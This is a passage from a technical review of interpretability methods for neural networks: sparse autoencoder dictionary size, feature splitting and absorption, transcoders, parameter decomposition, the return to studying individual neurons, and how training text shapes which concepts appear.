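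In 2024, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey suggested replacing sparsity with description length as the goal, and choosing the SAE that describes activations in the fewest bits. Unlike L0, description length takes account of dictionary size, since it takes more bits to say which latents are active when the dictionary is larger. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note, the method can only compare SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction errors, so it cannot choose L0 for a dictionary of a given size.

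Description length also depends on the code that turns latents into bits. Suppose that 4% of tokens start with L but are not "lion", and that 1% are "lion". The figures here count only the bits needed to record which latents are on, not their exact values. If the code describes each latent separately, the true features take about 0.367 bits per token and the absorbed version takes 0.323, so minimising description length again favours absorption. A different code could record whether the "lion" latent is on only when the "L" latent is on. The true features would then also take about 0.323 bits, and the criterion would barely favour either dictionary. But a researcher would have to decide that "lion" belongs under "L" before writing that code.

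## Does a larger dictionary approach a complete list?

Researchers choose an SAE's dictionary size before training, and they cannot judge from the usual loss whether they chose well. Shi and colleagues note that this size is separate from the number of features in the network, which is unknown. If Bricken and colleagues were right that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, a researcher who wanted the full list could keep training larger dictionaries until no new features appeared.

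Larger dictionaries include concepts that smaller ones leave out, but many of their latents represent narrower versions or combinations of concepts already in the smaller ones. A larger dictionary is therefore not necessarily more complete.

### One latent becomes many

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents for the same one-layer model. The smallest had one latent for base64 text, the next had three, and the largest had many more, a pattern they called feature splitting. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose made general continuations such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely. In the largest, a latent for "the" in writing about machine learning made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. Another, for "the" in abstract algebra, made "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely.

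Bricken and colleagues think the narrow latents are closer to the true features. In their view, the model stores groups of similar features in nearly the same direction, and a small dictionary covers each group with one less specific latent. But the true features could also be fewer and more basic, such as "the", "mathematics" and "computing", with the narrow latents being common combinations of them. The narrow latents' different predictions don't show which view is right, because the effects of "the" and "computing" added together might also promote "dataset". Bricken and colleagues noticed that latents sometimes merged as well as split between one dictionary and the next, as we would expect if some were combinations.

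### Three colours and three shapes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes. Each colour and each shape has its own direction, at right angles to the other five, and every input shows one coloured shape. The activation for a blue square is then the "blue" direction plus the "square" direction.

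A dictionary of six latents can have one latent for each colour and one for each shape, with two active on every input, while a dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, with only one active. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. By the same arithmetic as for "lion", the L1 penalty is 2 with six latents and 1.41 with nine, so training favours the combinations if the dictionary is large enough to include them.

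Two researchers studying the same network would reach different conclusions if one saw only the six latents and the other saw only the nine. The first would conclude that the network represents colour and shape separately. They would expect it to represent combinations that were not in its training data, and they might try to turn a blue square red by swapping one latent for another. The second would conclude that the network recognises nine kinds of object and has no general representation of blue.

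The nine directions do contain a clue that they are combinations. "Blue square" plus "red circle" equals "blue circle" plus "red square", which would be a strange coincidence if the nine were unrelated. Combinations also require many more latents as the number of attributes grows. If the shapes also came in three sizes, the basic features would need nine latents and the combinations would need 27.

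### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members cannot be divided further. Training with different seeds tests uniqueness. They tested completeness with eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, each with a dictionary twice the size of the previous one, from 768 to 98,304 latents. The average squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 rose only from 35 to 44. The first doubling reduced the error by 0.50 and the last by 0.07.

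A lower error could mean that the larger SAE has new concepts or that it has finer versions of old ones. To tell these apart, Leask and colleagues developed stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one:

1. Compare each latent's dictionary direction in the larger SAE with every direction in the smaller one, and record the highest cosine similarity.
2. If that similarity is below 0.7, call the latent novel and add it to the smaller SAE. Its contribution joins the sum that rebuilds the activation.
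3. If the similarity is higher, call it a reconstruction latent. Adding it would count the same information twice, so remove the similar latents from the smaller SAE and put their counterparts from the larger one in their place. When several latents resemble one another across the two SAEs, swap them as a group.
4. Measure the error and L0 along the way.

Once every latent has moved, the smaller SAE has become the larger one. The threshold of 0.7 came from adding latents one at a time. Latents below the threshold tended to reduce the error, and those above it tended to increase it.

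Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest, and adding them reduced the error by almost 10%. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it was not, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing information, not just approximating it coarsely.

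The larger dictionary had 1,536 latents and the smaller one had 768, but only 657 of the larger dictionary's latents covered something new. The other 879 covered roughly what the smaller dictionary's 768 had covered. Replacing the smaller dictionary's latents with these reduced L0 on average, so they represented similar information with fewer active latents. Some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

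Random differences between training runs probably do not explain the novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold. This test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's, because it compares only dictionary directions and allows several latents to have the same counterpart. The boundary between "novel" and "finer" is also partly a matter of judgement. For two public SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, a threshold of 0.4 worked best.

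Much larger dictionaries also have gaps. Templeton and colleagues (2026), in work first released in 2024, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

### Taking latents apart

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of one GPT-2 SAE instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

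The meta-SAE split the direction for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split the direction for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Overall, it explained 55% of the variance in the directions. In a test on 1,000 latents, the language model GPT-4o-mini used descriptions of each latent's meta-latents to choose among five options, and it chose the correct latent 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

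The meta-latents were also similar to the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. This is good evidence that many narrow latents in a large dictionary share parts with the broad latents of a small one.

It is weaker evidence that they consist of nothing else. A meta-SAE with 2,304 entries has to describe 49,152 directions through shared parts, whether or not the network builds them that way. The 45% of variance it leaves unexplained might include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, such as Max Planck. A model that stores different facts about the two men must be able to distinguish them. The five-way test would not detect such a loss, because the four wrong options were random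 latents.

In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) accepts that a latent for Einstein may be justified but tries to prevent unhelpful blends during training. The method trains an SAE and a small meta-SAE in alternation, and penalizes the main SAE for any direction that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. On GPT-2 Large, this reduced a measure of how often latents occur together by 7.5% and raised an automatic interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the new one had separate latents for the senses "excessively" and "also".

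These gains are small, and only 51.6% of matched latents had a higher score than before. The strongest penalty Levinson tried made latents occur together more often. The method also assumes that a latent is better when it is harder to build from shared parts. That assumption would be wrong for a feature such as "blue square" if the network represented the combination separately.

### If the dictionary never ran out

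Dorrell worked out what the L1 objective would produce with an unlimited dictionary. Suppose two latents, with unit directions w₁ and w₂, reconstruct an activation as a₁w₁ + a₂w₂. Their penalty is a₁ + a₂. A single latent pointing along the sum can give the same reconstruction with a penalty of ‖a₁w₁ + a₂w₂‖, which is smaller whenever the two directions differ. With enough latents, the lowest-penalty solution therefore uses at most one latent for each input. Two inputs can share a latent if they lie on the same ray from the SAE's constant term.

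An unlimited dictionary would therefore settle on a fixed set of latents, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, but that set would be a list of the directions in the training data. This list can be short. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, it used only four, one for each arm. In the example of colours and shapes, the list would have nine entries. Language-model activations point in a great many directions, so their list would be enormous, and adding latents would keep dividing concepts long after the dictionary had covered them.

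A trained SAE may never learn a complete list, because its encoder is too simple. A commenter on Till's *Do Sparse Autoencoders Find "True Features"?* (2024) observed that latents for neighbouring directions would probably activate together unless all inputs had the same magnitude. Another concern in the same discussion was that splitting common features could leave no room for rarer ones.

Recent evidence also suggests that training does not reach the best solution even on simple data. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, varied the dictionary size, the penalty and the share of nested features (those that occur only inside others). None of 200 training runs recovered the true dictionary, and none merged the nested features in the way the theory of the optimum predicts. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the learned directions typically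 had a similarity of only 0.5–0.7 to the nearest true one, and about ten times too many latents were active. The runs covered only ten of 165 planned combinations of settings, so other settings may give better results. But they show that a theory of the best possible dictionary can fail to predict the dictionary that training produces.

### Where the extra latents go

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies how splitting could crowd out rare features. It treats training as dividing latents among features. Feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, and training minimises the sum of pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where Lᵢ is the loss that remains on inputs with that feature.

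If each feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent is enough for it and a second gains nothing. An SAE with N latents then does best by covering the N most common features, so a larger dictionary always finds more of them. But if a feature is curved, additional latents can reduce the loss further by dividing the curve into finer pieces. Suppose a circle is present on one token in a hundred, and another latent would reduce the loss on it by 0.001, which lowers the average loss by 0.00001. A latent for a feature that occurs once in a million tokens can lower the average loss by at most about 0.000001, so refining the circle reduces it at least about ten times as much.

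Michaud and colleagues modeled how this affects large dictionaries by assuming that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α) and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was curved and all the others were simple, yet a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

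Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the shape of real features. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. The encoder's threshold may again be the reason. Suppose input strengths range from 0.5 to 2 and two neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9. An input of strength 2 in the first direction scores 1.8 on the second direction's latent, while an input of strength 0.5 in the second direction scores only 0.5, so any threshold that excludes the strong input also excludes the weak one.

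Real features probably vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument against their own concern. They also looked for crowding in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, since latents that share a curve should have very similar directions. They found few such latents, and in the one SAE they checked closely, the nearest neighbour of each was a dead latent. SAEs for Inception v1 had more, but these could be duplicates.

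Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found dilution of curved concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. This dilution uses up extra latents, but it does not show that rare features get fewer as a result.

### Training several sizes at once

Matryoshka SAEs are the main attempt to get the benefits of a large dictionary without losing general concepts. They nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Its smaller dictionaries contained the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 of those latents.

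In the example of colours and shapes, suppose that the full dictionary has nine latents and the smallest nested one has six. The first six latents must reconstruct all nine objects, and they can do so perfectly only by representing colours and shapes separately. The remaining three then have no error left to remove. But if the smallest nested dictionary has only three latents, it cannot represent all six features, and nothing ensures that the full dictionary represents them separately.

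Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Bussmann and colleagues then trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. On almost every measure, the Matryoshka SAEs stayed level or improved with size, while other designs often got worse. The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems of large SAEs come from a short-sighted training objective and are not fundamental.

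That is a strong reply to the claim that a large dictionary must lose its general concepts. It does less to show whether a dictionary is complete, because nothing in the method indicates when the list is long enough. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training does not guarantee that the same useful latents will appear across training runs or sparsity levels. Matryoshka SAEs were also among the five types that spread curved concepts over too many latents in Llama.

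### Dictionary size as a level of detail

Perhaps dictionaries of different sizes do not have to agree. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) describes the number of latents as a "knob" that sets the resolution at which a researcher sees the model. A world map and a street map can both be accurate even though they show different numbers of roads. Bricken and colleagues suggest starting with a small dictionary to find broad categories of behaviour, then using a larger one for the details.

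The comparison with maps works for base64, where three latents together covered what one had covered before. It works less well elsewhere. A street map still shows the motorways, but a large dictionary may have no latent for "blue", or may have one that fails to activate on particular cases. A world map leaves out small roads without moving the large ones, but a small dictionary's directions shift when it leaves features out, because of the hedging that Chanin and colleagues found.

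Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. They tested single latents as detectors on eight labelled datasets, and how accuracy changed with size varied by dataset. When they removed latents to erase one concept without harming others, larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not at every increase in size. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

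Researchers already make such choices. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical image analysis, compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as long as the activation. The smallest gave broad latents, and the largest gave fragmented latents and many dead ones, so the researchers used the middle size. *ELROND* (2026), a study of an image generator, increased the dictionary from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, but the number that ever activated rose only from 1,497 to 9,228, and the study kept the smallest size. It had trained each SAE on just 50,000 examples for a single concept, "monster", so a larger and more varied sample might have activated more latents.

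Choosing a dictionary size by task is sensible when a researcher can measure success. This is harder in the search for unknown dangers that Elhage and colleagues had in mind, because nobody can test how well a dictionary reveals a concept nobody has thought of. Leask and colleagues offer no rule for choosing the size in advance, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

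## What follows from the choice of where to look and what to rebuild?

Leask and colleagues trained all eight of their GPT-2 dictionaries on the same layer. Even a complete dictionary for that layer would not include features that appear only elsewhere in the network. Besides choosing an activation site, a researcher has to decide what the latents should reproduce, such as the activation itself, the layer's output or the network's final prediction.

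### What each site contains

In each layer of a transformer, attention heads fetch information from earlier tokens before the MLP does its work. Both add their results to the residual stream r:

r′ = r + attention output

r″ = r′ + MLP output

Suppose a model is given the prompt "Marie Curie was born in". In one layer, an attention head copies the name to the last token, and the MLP then adds "Warsaw". An SAE trained on the attention outputs could learn a latent for Curie but not one for Warsaw, and an SAE trained on the MLP outputs could do the reverse. The residual stream after the layer contains both, but the latents of an SAE trained there don't show which component added which.

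Some of what a network computes and stores does not appear at any of these sites. An attention head compares vectors called queries and keys to determine which earlier tokens to read, and the resulting attention pattern stays inside the head. The weights also store many other people's birthplaces, which affect the activations only when they are relevant to the text.

A feature can also build up over several layers. If three MLPs each add a third of the "Warsaw" direction, its strength in the residual stream reaches 1, and an SAE that leaves it out has a squared error of 1. In each MLP's output the strength is only a third, so the error from leaving it out is only 1/9. Separate SAEs trained on the three outputs might all drop the feature to make room for stronger ones. Crosscoders avoid this by sharing latents across layers.

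The residual stream carries most of its contents forward, so its contents at neighbouring layers are similar. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) cites earlier work showing that SAEs on nearby layers of the residual stream learn very similar latents, while SAEs on nearby MLPs learn disjoint sets. A dictionary for one MLP is therefore of little use for predicting the latents an SAE would learn on the next.

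How much there is to find also varies by layer. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method splits weights instead of activations, so its counts don't carry over directly to SAEs, but they gave every layer the same budget of 9,728 parts.

| Layer | Parts in use after training | Parts needed per token |
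|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |

The first layer used more than four times as many parts as the second. A researcher who studied only the second layer would have had a poor idea of how much the others contain.

Even within one MLP, the choice of site affects how neurons compare with SAE latents. The MLP in this model expands 768 numbers into 3,072 neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and compresses the result back to 768 numbers. Each entry of the output is therefore a mixture of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from neurons' own activations can be as sparse as circuits built from SAE latents. Comparing SAE latents with the MLP's output entries instead would make neurons look worse than they are.

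### Error in the activation or error in the prediction

An ordinary SAE prioritizes whatever accounts for most of the variation in the activations. Suppose two features lie at right angles and each is present on half of all tokens. The first has strength 2, but later layers don't use it. The second has strength 0.5 and determines the next word. Leaving out the first adds 2 to the average squared error, while leaving out the second adds only 0.125. An SAE with room for only one of them will therefore keep the first.

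Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the target to avoid this. They replaced the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the network, and penalised the difference between the new predictions and the original ones. They kept the network's weights fixed and retained the L1 penalty on the latents. They compared three SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, each starting with 46,080 latents.

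| Training target | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in GPT-2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The final prediction | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The final prediction and all later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained end-to-end on predictions preserved GPT-2's performance as well as an ordinary SAE did, with fewer than half as many active latents. Its dictionary directions were also less tightly clustered, which suggests that some of the fine distinctions in ordinary dictionaries make little difference to what GPT-2 predicts. Larger dictionaries and more data did not close the gap for ordinary SAEs, but end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

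But an SAE trained only on predictions can match the network's predictions through a different computation. In the Curie example, it could write the direction for the word "Warsaw" straight into the stream, so later layers would not need to compute the answer. Braun and colleagues found signs of this kind of shortcut. The predictions matched, but the activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE. The latents also varied with the random seed.

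The third SAE in the table has an extra penalty for errors in later activations. The penalty brought those activations about as close to the originals as an ordinary SAE does, with a modest rise in L0. It also brings back some of the problem, because it rewards the SAE for reproducing variation in later layers whether or not the network uses it.

End-to-end training is better suited to explaining a network's predictions than to finding hidden knowledge. If a model detected that it was being tested but behaved no differently as a result, an ordinary SAE might have a latent for this, while nothing in end-to-end training would push an SAE to learn one.

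### Do transcoders do better than SAEs?

Transcoders change the target in another way, by predicting an MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested them on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

Paulo and colleagues later compared the two on the same models and data, with the same number of latents and the same K. To score interpretability, they had a language model write an explanation of each latent from examples. A scorer then used the explanation to judge whether the highlighted words in other texts were ones that activated the latent. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from the input directly to the output:

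y′ = D · TopK(Wx + b) + Sx + c

The table gives their results with 32 active latents.

| Model | Explanation score, SAE | Explanation score, skip transcoder | Rise in model's loss, SAE | Rise in model's loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

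The gain in explanation scores seems to come from the change of target, since a plain transcoder on Pythia-160M scored 85.4%. The lower loss depends on the skip connection. Without it, the transcoder raised Pythia-160M's loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did. The skip connection is a dense matrix that computes part of the transcoder's output without using any latents, and Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to future work. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a component that nobody has explained. Absorption was about as common in transcoders as in SAEs.

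A language model with known parts allows a more direct comparison. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at once. Each MLP output is then a sum of eight known directions. They trained a TopK SAE and a TopK transcoder on one layer, each with the correct dictionary size and K. The average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Transcoders also did better at other values of K and in BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions.

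This test favours transcoders, because the MLP has almost exactly the form of a TopK transcoder. A transcoder could match it perfectly by copying its weights, while the SAE must infer from the output which neurons were active. Even so, the transcoder's directions were often well off the true ones, since a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. It still reproduced the outputs closely, with a normalised reconstruction error of only 0.01.

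### Matching a layer without copying how it works

Two sorting programs can produce the same outputs with different algorithms. Similarly, a transcoder can match the outputs of the part of the network it replaces while computing them differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, explains why this problem is less serious for SAEs. A transcoder is meant to describe how the network performs a computation, so that description can be false. An SAE isn't meant to describe this, though its latents may be inconvenient for studying the computation.

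Olah used a layer that takes the absolute value of each entry of its input. Two neurons per entry are enough, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on this layer found almost exactly that solution. But when 5% of the training inputs were the same point p, with 1 in the first three entries and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder learned an extra latent for p. A latent of this kind could compute

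p · ReLU(p · x − 2)

When the input x is p, p · x is 3, so the latent has a value of 1 and adds 1 to each of the first three outputs. If only two of the first three input entries are 1, p · x is 2 and the latent is off. This solution needs only one active latent at p, where the faithful solution needs three. The ordinary latents for the three entries shifted so that they no longer activated at p, much as the "L" latent in the earlier example learned not to activate on "lion".

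If the first entry falls from 1 to 0.9, only the first output of the real layer falls to 0.9. In the transcoder, if the ordinary latents stay off, the special latent's value falls to 0.9, which lowers all three outputs. The transcoder is accurate at p and the latent is easy to interpret, but the latent wrongly implies that the layer has memorized p. Olah found that this error requires both repeated data and a sparsity penalty.

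Olah suggests comparing Jacobians, the tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, as a possible remedy. For the first three entries at p, the real layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the special latent's has ones everywhere. Penalising the difference removed the special latent, although some ordinary latents remained slightly wrong. The remedy is limited because a transcoder's Jacobian can be manipulated through latents that have large weights but are barely active. Also, if the network is in superposition, its own Jacobian probably includes interference that an explanation should leave out.

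It's hard to say how much this matters in language models. Many texts recur in training data, but models memorise some of them, and a latent for a memorised text would be faithful to the model. Olah also points out that transcoders can't diverge much from the network, because each must match the network's true activations after a single step.

Cross-layer transcoders have more room to misrepresent the network's computation, since their latents can write to several later layers. Suppose one layer combines features A and B into D, and the next combines D with C into E. A faithful account uses one latent to detect A and B and write D, and another to detect D and C and write E. But if A, B and C are all present before the first of these layers, a single latent could detect all three and write both D and E. A second latent could write D when A and B are present without C. Both accounts reproduce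 every output, but when all three features are present, the faithful one needs two active latents and the shortcut needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the shortcut, which hides E's dependence on D. A researcher could expose the error by removing D from the real network and seeing E disappear.

Anthropic (2025) uses cross-layer transcoders for circuit tracing, which draws a graph of how latents contribute to a particular output. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so if a model answers a multiple-choice question by attending to the right option, the graph can show that the option's letter moved to the end of the text, but not how the attention head picked that option. Whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct enters the graph as an error term. Adding these terms back makes the graph's output match the model's for that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that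 the latents explain the output. The same limits apply to the case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025).

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the network's own weights into parts instead of building a substitute for a layer. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an early version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) but had not yet scaled it beyond toy models. It looked for parts that were as simple as possible and added up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input.

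The method that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to their four-layer model writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

M ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of direction v is present in the activation and writes that amount of direction u. For each token, a separate small network estimates each part's importance on a scale from 0 to 1. A part with importance 0 should be removable, fully or partly, without changing the model's output. Training tests this with random removals and with an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of removals.

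The adversary matters because parts can cancel each other out. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that tested only that removal might classify both as unnecessary. The adversary can remove just one, which changes the output, so this method classifies both as important.

The model has 24 weight matrices, excluding those that convert tokens to and from activations, and the researchers allowed 38,912 parts. Training used only 9,972 of them, and each token needed 205 on average. Bushnaq and colleagues also report less splitting than in transcoders. The budget alone therefore did not determine the number of parts, though it can with an SAE's dictionary. The method also handles attention, where many of the parts it found span several heads.

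The decomposition is still only an approximation. With all the parts active, the model's loss was 2.72, close to the original 2.71. With only the parts whose importance was above zero, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Predictions held up fairly well after 20 steps of adversarial search but collapsed by 160. The researchers note that complete robustness may not be desirable, but it is unclear how much is enough.

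They also compared their method with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. Their method damaged predictions less for a given number of active parts, but it had learned to match the final output, while the standard transcoders had learned to match activations. The advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on the same objectives, although the transcoders overfitted to whichever objective they were trained on.

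Parameter decomposition applies several of the SAE's assumptions to weights. It assumes that a matrix is a sum of simple parts and that only a few of them matter on each token. It also assumes that the network is modular and that a part is unused if removing it leaves the output unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident their losses are the best choices. They added a penalty to discourage merging unrelated computations into one part, because some runs seemed to do this with two computations.

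### Going back to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the original reason for training dictionaries was weaker than it had seemed. Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the cat-and-car neuron in Inception v1, argues in an October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons like this. According to a report in MIT Technology Review that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars.

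Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, instead of unrelated things. In Qwen3-32B, a recent language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. The figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Its history suggests a single job, but someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily count two.

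Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented related concepts.

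The 1% figure concerns two concepts at once, so it doesn't rule out a neuron that contributes different things in different texts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons. Most neurons had one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

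That result came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left the block that processes every token untouched. With that block included, Qwen3.6 kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with 7.8% in the experts alone. A full explanation of one prediction could therefore involve a great many neurons, though these results don't show that individual neurons are hard to interpret.

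Studying neurons directly needs no learned dictionary, sparsity penalty or chosen dictionary size, but it assumes that the network's own nonlinear units are the right parts to study. This is reasonable inside an MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no equivalent units. Rotating it and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it could change the entries in its activations without changing what the model computes.

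Superposition may be common at one site and rare at another. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the residual stream needs compression more than the MLPs do, and that computing with compressed features in the MLPs would create too much interference. Theoretical work by Shi and colleagues gives this view some support. They report that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them.

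Linsefors, who also worked on the four-layer decomposition, points out that the decomposition found fewer parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, more than the 9,972 parts in use across all its decomposed weights, including attention. This is only weak evidence against superposition in the MLPs, since the decomposition may merge some mechanisms and miss others. If the MLPs have no superposition, the usual argument for dictionaries with more entries than dimensions still applies to the residual stream but not to MLP neurons, which were the activation site for run A/1.

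## How does the training text decide which concepts appear?

An SAE learns only from the activations that its training text produces. Different texts activate different features, so two researchers who use different texts can get different dictionaries from the same layer of the same network.

### Common concepts come first

The loss is an average over all tokens, so an SAE with a limited number of latents favours features that are common in the training text over those that are rare in it.

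Suppose an SAE has room for one more latent, and the candidates are "request for something harmful" and "heading in a chemistry article", which are equally strong when they occur. In web text, harmful requests might occur on one token in a million and chemistry headings on one in ten thousand, so the SAE learns the chemistry latent. If the same network is run on chatbot conversations instead, harmful requests might occur on one token in a thousand and chemistry headings on one in a hundred thousand, so the SAE learns the harmful-request latent.

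Rare features are also slower to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that averaging over inputs makes the update to a latent's dictionary direction proportional to the feature's frequency. With plain gradient descent, training corrects the same error a thousand times more slowly if the feature is a thousand times rarer. The paper proposes an update rule that divides out this factor, but no update rule can learn a feature that never activates on the training text.

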